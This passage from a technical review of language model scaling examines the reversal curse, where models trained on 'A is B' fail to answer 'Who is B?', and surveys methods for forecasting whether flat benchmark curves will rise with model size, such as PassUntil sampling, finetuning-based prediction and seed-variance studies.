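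An experiment could test whether the ability to solve ARC puzzles comes mainly from pretraining or from reasoning training. A laboratory would pretrain five or six sizes of one model family on the same text, then give them all the same reasoning training, with no ARC-style puzzles in either stage. It would test each model on newly written puzzles before and after reasoning training, both with immediate answers and with a fixed token limit for reasoning. If the ability comes from pretraining, scores after reasoning training should rise steeply with model size, and even a small amount of reasoning training should produce most of the gain. If it comes from reasoning training, scores should depend mainly on how much of that training a model received, and small models should score nearly as well as large ones.

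For a fair comparison, the models without reasoning training would also need prompts that show worked solutions and a check of each proposed rule against the example pairs. Otherwise, a large gain after reasoning training might only mean that the model had learned to test its own guesses, which Greenblatt's external program did for GPT-4o.

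## Facts learned in one direction only

Language models often can't recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. For example, a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer "Who is B?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the problem its name.

*The Reversal Curse* tests models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. A model that learns this from sentences starting with his name can't answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" The paper reports a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but didn't name Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

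"A is B" is shorthand for any relation that has an inverse. The reverse of "Ann is Bob's mother" is "Bob is Ann's son", not "Bob is Ann's mother". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the names when the relation doesn't allow it tests for a different error, which is reversing relations too readily.

### Finetuning on invented people

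Berglund and colleagues invented people so that the models' original training text could not contain facts about them. They wrote 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first, and 30 in both orders, in separate documents. With 30 paraphrases for each order, this made 3,600 short documents. They then finetuned GPT-3 models, which means they continued the training on this small dataset, and tested each fact with ten new prompts. The table gives exact-match accuracy for the 175-billion-parameter model.

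| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly a product of the scoring, since a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name.

Reverse accuracy stayed near zero at every training setting they tried on the smallest GPT-3 and on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and when they trained the smallest GPT-3 on 40,000 documents. They also described some people in both orders to teach the models that such facts are reversible, but this didn't help.

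In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on instructions for answering particular questions. On held-out questions, the models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time when it gave the question before the answer, but less than 7% of the time when it gave the answer first. They attributed the lower figure to chance.

### The probability of the correct name

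An exact-match score of zero can hide partial learning, as it did on long sums. Berglund and colleagues therefore also gave the models each description and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the finetuning data. A model that had learned part of the reverse link would assign the correct name a slightly higher probability, even if it never wrote that name.

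They finetuned each model size three times. The table gives the average log-probability of the correct name minus that of the random name, so a positive number means the correct name was more likely on average.

| Parameters | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Smallest p-value (t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −0.15 | −0.43 | −0.97 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.99 | −0.28 | −0.45 | 0.11 |
| 6.7 billion | −0.80 | −0.56 | −0.94 | 0.07 |
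| 175 billion | −0.19 | −0.70 | +0.28 | 0.62 |

None of the 12 runs showed a statistically significant difference between the probabilities of the correct name and a random one, and the gap didn't grow with model size. In 11 runs, the correct name was less probable. This may be because some of the random names belonged to people whose descriptions came first in training, so the models had learned to produce those names after a description.

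With only 30 names per run, the test could have missed a small gain. In the one run with a positive gap, the p-value implies that the correct name could have been up to about four times as probable as a random one. But the correct name's typical probability in that run was only about 1 in 50,000. A model of the same size wrote the correct name 96.7% of the time when the question matched the training order.

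The reversal curse is the strongest candidate for a real scaling failure because neither exact match nor a continuous comparison of right and wrong answers improved across a 500-fold range of model sizes.

An important limit of the test is that all the models learned the new facts through finetuning. It shows that a larger pretrained model didn't generalise better from a few thousand added sentences, but pretraining might work differently. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Grosse and colleagues suggesting that pretraining doesn't work differently. Grosse's team applied influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affects an output, to pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Documents that gave the two items in the same order as the question had far more influence than documents in the reverse order. The method relies on several approximations, and the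 models were private.

### Celebrities and their parents

To test real knowledge, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent's name, GPT-4 named the child in only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its accuracy in the other direction on those pairs is 100% by definition. This selection exaggerates the gap. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which could have made it less likely to answer. Llama models without such training were also much better at naming parents than children, so the training can't be the whole explanation.

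Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in GPT-4's training text. Berglund and colleagues suspect that sentences putting the parent first are rarer, but they treat this experiment as tentative evidence.

### Why next-token training favours one order

The probability of a statement that links A and B can be split in two ways:

$$p(A,B) = p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(B)\,p(A \mid B).$$

Training on "A is B" raises $p(B \mid A)$, because the model has to predict B after reading A. If the model stored a single consistent distribution over pairs, $p(A \mid B)$ would rise too. But a language model computes each probability from the preceding text, and nothing in its training forces these two probabilities to agree. *The Factorization Curse* (2024), by researchers at Meta and MIT, names this problem and argues that it is inherent in next-token prediction.

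Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's internal representation of A. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also make sense, but the update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A. A larger network trained the same way has the same gap in its training signal, so there is little reason to expect size alone to fix the problem.

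Other researchers have attributed the reversal curse to asymmetric weights, a bias in how models recall facts, or tangled representations of concepts, according to *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026). These could all be effects of next-token training, so they don't necessarily compete with it as an explanation.

### Models trained from scratch

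Training a model from scratch lets a researcher control all of its training text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birth date, university and employer. They then trained the models to answer reverse questions, which give a person's attributes and ask for the name, about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

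The models scored near zero, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Training on several differently worded biographies of each person didn't help, and neither did using 50 times as much data and models 5.5 times as large. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some of the attributes came before the name.

They found a similar gap in GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

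These results don't show whether models fail because of word order or because they don't understand inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested the two explanations separately using invented families. After reading "A is the father of B", their models correctly answered "Who is the son of A?" more than 95% of the time in the best settings. No sentence had stated that B is the son of A, so the models had learned that "son" is the inverse of "father". But accuracy dropped substantially when the question gave B and asked for A, reversing the order in the training text.

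The drop didn't appear in a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Training on both orders reduced the drop. Zhu and colleagues conclude that word order is the main cause.

### Changing the prompt or the training text

The simplest remedy is to put the fact in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues did this, with three solved examples, GPT-3 models from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters reversed every fact correctly, and the 350-million-parameter model scored at least 96.7%. Even small models can reverse a statement in the prompt, so the failure is in retrieving facts from their weights.

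Another remedy is to include both orders in the training text. Paraphrases help only if they change the order, which is why Berglund's 30 paraphrases per fact made no difference. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, produced both orders automatically by training on every string both forwards and backwards, while keeping chosen parts such as names intact. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of compute. When trained on the same amount of text, which took twice as many training tokens, they also did better on standard tasks.

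*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* describes a lighter method that adds regularising examples to the training data without otherwise changing training. The method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversals from near zero to only 40%.

### Other training objectives

A researcher can also change what the model has to predict. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared next-token prediction with two other objectives. In masked language modelling, the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In masked finetuning, a left-to-right model reads a sentence with some words hidden and then writes out the full sentence. During training, most facts appeared in both directions, but the facts used for testing appeared in only one.

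| Dataset | Next-token prediction | Masked language modelling | Masked finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Berglund's invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The next-token model trained on 39,800 sequences of artificial relations, nearly all of them facts stated in both directions, and still couldn't reverse the 200 test facts. The two masked columns aren't directly comparable on the last two datasets because they come from different pretrained models, BERT-Large and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

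Allen-Zhu and Li argued that a bidirectional model can't fix the problem because such models already struggle to recall facts in the forward direction. BERT's high scores are hard to reconcile with this, since BERT evidently recalled most of these facts.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then changed the masking so that the model never had to predict the source entity, the A in "A is B". Reversal accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets. Reading in both directions therefore isn't enough, because the model has to practise producing the name it will later need. They also found that the model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, as if it had stored them separately, though their test could detect only linear links between the two.

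Evidence on diffusion language models is mixed. Zhu and colleagues saw no reversal curse in theirs, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses in which reversal failures persist. One proposed reason is that names split into several tokens are harder to recover. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) concludes that the remedies all aim to expose the model to facts in both directions.

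### Guessing and checking

A model that can reason before answering can work around the problem by thinking of possible names, recalling what it knows about each in the direction it learned, and stopping when one fits. Allen-Zhu and Li observed GPT-4 doing something similar with the Bible. To find the verse before a given one, it wrote down the verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts print verse numbers both before and after the verses.

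Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with Berglund's invented celebrities. After ordinary finetuning, the model failed on reverse questions even with 16 attempts. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason about what it had stored. In one example, the model searched for a free-diver who had swum with the Kraken by going through a long list of people, including an architect and a hoverboard racer.

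The reasoning model scored well above chance, but its accuracy on a single attempt was low, and far below that of a model with the facts in its prompt. It often misjudged whether a candidate fitted, and it could only check names it generated. The dataset has 120 names, but in practice a model trying to identify a composer may have thousands to check. Reasoning worked much better when the model could reach the answer by combining other facts it had learned.

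Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Of the facts GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, both without reasoning. Reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones for any model.

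A model can answer the multiple-choice questions correctly even if it learned the link in only one direction. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk club, the direction it learned, and check for a match. The results therefore don't establish Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that the models have learned the link in both directions and only fail to recall it. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of check to train another model. Its teacher models struggle to name a child from a parent but can judge a proposed pair in the child-to-parent direction, and those judgements become training labels.

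### How far the failure reaches

None of these studies found that scale alone removes the reversal curse. Berglund tested GPT-3 models up to 175 billion parameters, and a finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much newer model, also failed. Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts Gemma 3 models failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share they stored but couldn't recall grew. That second share grew partly because a model that stores more facts has more facts it can fail to recall.

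The verdict applies to models trained by next-token prediction, on facts that appear in only one order, when the model answers without reasoning or looking anything up. It doesn't mean that models can't reverse a relation. Facts that appear in both orders in the training text are unaffected, which can hide the problem on ordinary benchmarks. Suppose a model recalls 80% of the facts it has seen in the same order as the question, and 95% of a benchmark's facts appear in both orders, the rest only in the direct order. The model would score 80% on direct questions and 76% on reverse ones, even if it could never reverse a fact it had seen in only one order.

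A larger training set states more facts in both orders, so reverse scores can rise with scale even though the models still can't reverse a fact they have seen in only one order. Golovneva and colleagues expect the problem to persist even with trillions of training tokens, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. To test a new model for the reversal curse, researchers therefore have to control the order in which its training data states each fact, as Berglund's team did with facts about invented people.

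## Forecasting whether a flat curve will rise

Three-digit addition and the reversal curse would have looked much the same in results from only the small GPT-3 models. Accuracy on both stayed near zero from a few hundred million parameters to several billion. At 175 billion parameters, the model got 80% of the sums right but still couldn't reverse a fact it had learned in one direction. The forecasting problem is to tell these two kinds of task apart using only the small models.

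Researchers have mainly tried measuring success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect, finetuning small models on the task, and learning from how other models did on other tasks.

### Sampling until an answer is right

A test that allows one attempt per question can't detect an accuracy much below 3/n. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, got around this by adding attempts instead of questions. In their method, PassUntil, the model writes random answers to a question until $r$ of them are correct, with $r$ set to 1 or 2. The estimated success rate is $r$ divided by the number of attempts:

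$$\mathrm{PU} = \frac{r}{K}.$$

They stop at $10^5$ attempts, so the method can detect a success rate of about 1 in 100,000 on a single question. If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, the same reasoning as for long sums gives

$$\mathrm{PU}(N) \approx \exp\left(-cN^{-\alpha}\right),$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Plotting $\log(-\log \mathrm{PU})$ against $\log N$ then gives a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to larger models.

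Suppose a model with 100 million parameters needs 50,000 attempts on average to answer a question correctly, and one with 1 billion needs 500. On a 100-question test with one attempt each, both would probably score zero. The negative logarithms of their success rates are 10.8 and 6.2, a fall of 43% for a tenfold increase in size. If each further tenfold increase brings the same percentage fall, the next two values are 3.6 and 2.1, which means success rates of 2.8% at 10 billion parameters and 13% at 100 billion. Small errors grow quickly in this calculation. If the 1-billion-parameter model really needs 250 attempts, the forecasts become 6% and 24%.

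Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used the models up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the performance of the largest one. The table gives success rates, in percent, for writing short programs, reasoning about dates and guessing a film from emoji. The last two columns compare one curve fitted to the whole test with separate curves for each question.

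| Task | Training text | Actual | One curve | Curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Code | 5.99 | 6.55 | 5.99 |
| Programs | Mixed | 4.28 | 5.19 | 4.40 |
| Dates | Mixed | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji films | Mixed | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

Separate curves help because success rates on easy questions approach 100% while those on hard ones are still near zero. For questions that the small models almost never got right, the researchers estimated the missing success rates from the loss on the correct answer. Their headline result, an error of 0.05%, comes from the first row. The per-question forecast for emoji films was 19% too high.

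These forecasts are good, but they cover only a small increase in scale. The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and training it took about 2.6 times as much compute because the number of training tokens also grew, at 20 per parameter.

The estimate $1/K$ is also too high on average if a researcher stops at the first correct answer ($r = 1$), because an early lucky success produces a very large estimate. For a true success rate of 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about seven times too high. Waiting for two successes reduces the error to a factor of about two. With $r = 1$, the bias is larger for small models because their success rates are lower, which makes progress look slower than it is.

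#### When the line bends

Hu and colleagues also found tasks that don't follow the straight line. They tested the models on eight BIG-bench tasks in which the prompt teaches an unusual pattern, such as an odd date format. On five of the tasks, improvement sped up as the models grew, even on the transformed scale. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in $10^5$ attempts. They fitted curves to these tasks but did not forecast how larger models would perform.

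They prove that combining several reasoning steps can't cause such a speed-up if each step follows its own straight line. The negative logarithm of the combined success rate is the sum

$$\sum_i c_i N^{-\alpha_i},$$

and as $N$ grows, the step that improves most slowly dominates the sum. Compounding steps can make accuracy rise steeply on an ordinary plot, but on this scale the curve slows down. The researchers suggest instead that a model may have several internal mechanisms for the same task, and that a faster-improving one eventually takes over. A curve built from two such mechanisms fitted the results better, though they describe their test of the idea as superficial. Lucky guessing could play the part of the slower mechanism.

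In a rough check on three-digit addition, a straight line fitted to the six GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters predicts 1.2% accuracy at 13 billion and 2.7% at 175 billion. The actual scores were 8.4% and 80.4%. Repeated random sampling, which OpenAI didn't use for these scores, might have revealed an earlier rise.

### Finetuning small models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when models will start to succeed from prompting alone, using only models that fail. They noticed that finetuning a model on a task makes the flat part of the curve end earlier, and that more finetuning examples move the end of the flat part further. They worked in four steps:

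1. They took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, which scored at or near chance when given only a prompt.
2. They finetuned every checkpoint several times, each time on a different number of examples from the task.
3. For each number of examples, they estimated the pretraining loss at which scores started to rise.
4. They fitted a curve to these estimates and extended it down to the handful of examples that a prompt contains.

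If $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, their formula for the score is

$$\text{score} = B + A\max(E - L,\,0),$$

so the score stays at $B$ until the loss falls below $E$, then rises in a straight line. The turning point depends on the number of finetuning examples $D$ through

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants. The method thus avoids the weakness of Du and colleagues' tipping point in the loss, which they could find only with models that had already crossed it.

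Snell and colleagues checked the forecasts against OpenLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used MMLU, the school maths problems in GSM8K, a test of commonsense questions, and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. All four forecasts of the turning point were within 0.1 of the true loss.

That margin covers a wide range of model sizes. In a separate forecast for LLaMA 2, they equate a drop of 0.15 in loss with growth from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in loss would put the predicted turning point at nearly three times the correct model size, or about a third of it.

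They also removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful forecast. On MMLU, the earliest successful forecast used models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to beat chance. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on the commonsense questions. Forecasting 4-fold ahead from the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher would reach only about 30 billion parameters, far short of the next model in that family.

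The LLaMA 2 forecast concerns APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The three LLaMA 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues forecast that a model trained the same way would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't test the forecast because they had no such model.

They don't know why finetuning moves the turning point. It might bring out an ability the model already has or teach a new one. If it teaches a new one, small models could respond well to finetuning on a task that ordinary pretraining never teaches, and the forecast would predict a rise that doesn't happen.

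### Learning from other tasks and models

A forecaster can also train a predictor on past results. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt.

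They measured success with $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. The table shows how $R^2$ changed as they hid more from the predictor.

| What they hid | $R^2$ | Typical error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random results | 0.95 | 5 |
| Some tasks for some families | 0.86 | 8 |
| The largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 13 |
| The largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 27 |

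The first two rows mostly test how well the predictor fills gaps. If it has a model's score with one and three solved examples, predicting the score with two is easy. In the second row, it still has scores for the hidden families on other tasks and for the hidden tasks in other families. This also explains why it predicted emergent tasks almost as well as the rest ($R^2$ of 0.94 against 0.95), since it can use a jump in one family to predict a jump in a similar one.

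The last two rows are the closest to real forecasting, because nobody can train on results from a model that doesn't exist yet. An $R^2$ of 0.15 is little better than guessing the average score for every task. PaLM was probably a hard case because scores on 42 BIG-bench tasks rose sharply only in that family. When Ye and colleagues trained the predictor on 10% of the largest PaLM's results, $R^2$ rose to 0.68. Testing a new model on a small sample helps a lot, but a developer can do that only after paying to train it.

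When the predictor was wrong, it tended to overestimate, and it sometimes predicted jumps that never happened. The researchers had removed tasks on which every model scored zero, so the results don't show how well it would predict curves that stay flat at zero.

### Runs that learn the task and runs that don't

All three methods usually rely on one trained model per size. Two models with the same size, data and training recipe can still differ, because training starts from random parameter values and researchers usually shuffle the data at random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices.

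In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, then tested them on 40 digits. As on MMLU, the scores at many sizes formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned to handle longer sums and one of runs that hadn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common score jumped abruptly when successes outnumbered failures. The clusters again persisted under a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

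A single run at each model size can be misleading. Suppose a run scores 100% if it learns a task and 0% if it doesn't, and the chance of learning it is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five model sizes. The average over many runs rises in equal steps. A researcher who trains one model per size will see a single jump 57% of the time, a curve that falls at least once 41% of the time, and a flat curve the remaining 2% of the time. If two laboratories trained the same family, one could report an emergent ability and the other inverse scaling without either making a mistake.

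Some U-shaped curves may come from changes in how often training runs succeed. When Zhao and colleagues widened models trained to count, the average score fell and then rose because the success rate changed. The average among successful runs rose throughout.

A flat curve is also weaker evidence than it seems, because small models can all fail by chance at a task they are able to learn. If each of three small models had a 10% chance of learning a task, all three would fail 73% of the time. Even ten failed runs at one size would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

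In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in Pythia models trained on ordinary text. They tested ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten seeds did at 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned the task earlier in training on average.

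The probability of the correct token stayed very low until shortly before each model succeeded, then jumped. At the same time, the model's attention patterns changed, which determine the earlier tokens it uses. Copying the new patterns into the previous checkpoint recovered most of the improvement. A continuous score would have given little warning because there was almost no gradual improvement to measure.

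These experiments used small models and mostly simple tasks, and the variation between runs shrank as models grew, so one run may be enough for an easy skill in a very large model. Results vary most near a threshold, where a forecaster most needs reliable data. A developer can't afford to train a frontier model 80 times, but training cheap small models repeatedly would show whether a flat curve hides a few successes.

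### The methods against the earlier cases

The five explanations of a flat curve test each method differently.

| Cause | PassUntil | Finetuning | Other BIG-bench results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Works if guessing scores almost zero | Can work, but rescoring is cheaper | Weak, since it learns from the same scores |
| Threshold | Works if small models sometimes succeed and the trend holds | Up to about 4 times the compute ahead | Works if another family has crossed it |
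| Missing working | Covers only the prompts tested | Covers only the prompts tested | Covers only the prompts tested |
| Competing behaviour | Fails on two-option tasks | Formula can't represent a fall | Works if another family has shown the turn |
| Training doesn't teach the task | Can mistake luck for progress | May show no response, correctly | No warning if all families fail |

PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice questions, because a guesser soon picks the right option. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which rules out MMLU, Word in Context, web of lies and most of the inverse scaling tasks. PassUntil can also mislead on written answers. In one of Berglund's runs on reversed facts, the correct name had a typical probability of about 1 in 50,000. With 100,000 attempts, a model would write such a name at least once about 86% of the time, even though the test showed no reliable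 sign that the model gave the correct name a higher probability than a random one. To tell luck from knowledge, a researcher would also have to count how often the model writes comparable wrong names. Hu's team had a similar problem with films whose titles are common words, such as "It", and removed them.

Finetuning gives a better forecast in this case. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed on new reverse questions even after training on others, and a forecaster who saw that finetuning didn't help at any size would be right not to predict a rise.

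If a curve is flat because models answer without writing out their steps, no method that tests only direct answers can predict the rise. In 2022, a forecast from direct answers on BIG-Bench Hard would have missed the gains that existing models made as soon as they wrote out their steps. Extending the LLaMA curve on ARC would likewise have missed how much a small model gained from brief training on each puzzle's examples.

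Testing the separate steps of a task may help forecast whether a flat curve will rise. Berti and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues that uses simpler proxy tasks to predict performance on harder ones. For the web of lies task, a proxy could ask whether one person's claim is true. If errors on single claims fell steadily with model size, a researcher could estimate when a model that writes out its steps would solve a whole chain of claims, even while direct answers stayed at chance.

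Competing behaviour is harder to forecast because the curve changes direction. On Hindsight Neglect, extrapolating from the scores of the two smallest PaLM models would have predicted that the largest would fail, but it did well.

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo proposed forecasting this kind of curve by fitting separate trends to the easy and hard questions, averaging them and converting the result to accuracy. Their forecasts on MMLU, arithmetic and Persian questions followed the later rise better than an ordinary S-shaped curve did.

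However, they placed the cutoff between small and large models by eye, which a real forecaster couldn't do because the rise would not have happened yet. They also chose the shapes of the trends after seeing the pattern. For hard questions they used a quadratic. If it starts as the left side of a U, it must eventually turn upwards, so the forecast will predict a rise even on a task that never improves.

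### Forecasting scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer work has mostly confirmed that scores on individual benchmarks are hard to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task scores change with pretraining loss. After a suitable transformation of the scores, a straight line fitted the data closely in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely.

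The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes more encouraging work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that pretraining loss corresponds to ability across sizes, architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the training data stays the same. Companies usually change the data between generations, so this finding is more useful to a developer planning a larger version of its own model than to an outsider.

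*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) predicts benchmark scores without a model family, by having language models estimate them from written descriptions. GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 14.7 points on the 2023–2024 data and 14.8 on the 2025 data. An error that large is enough to make a model at chance on a four-option test (25%) look like one that scores 40%.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) covers 34 models from ten companies. It predicts each company's scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, from its models' software engineering scores, using a relationship fitted on the other nine companies. This method can estimate a missing leaderboard score, but it needs the new model's software engineering score first, so it can't show whether training the model would be worthwhile.

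Forecasts also go out of date when the questions change. According to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), the error in predicting a model's score on next month's LiveCodeBench programming problems more than doubles when the evaluation used for the forecast is twelve months old instead of one. The model is the same throughout, so this error adds to any uncertainty about scale.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked frontier models to forecast how training runs would develop from their curves so far. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had overall skill scores of −0.11, −0.05 and −0.16, and the uncertainty ranges all included zero, which conventionally means no better than a simple baseline. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context of the run as well as the curve increased its error by 27%. On flat stretches, the models forecast gains that did not occur.
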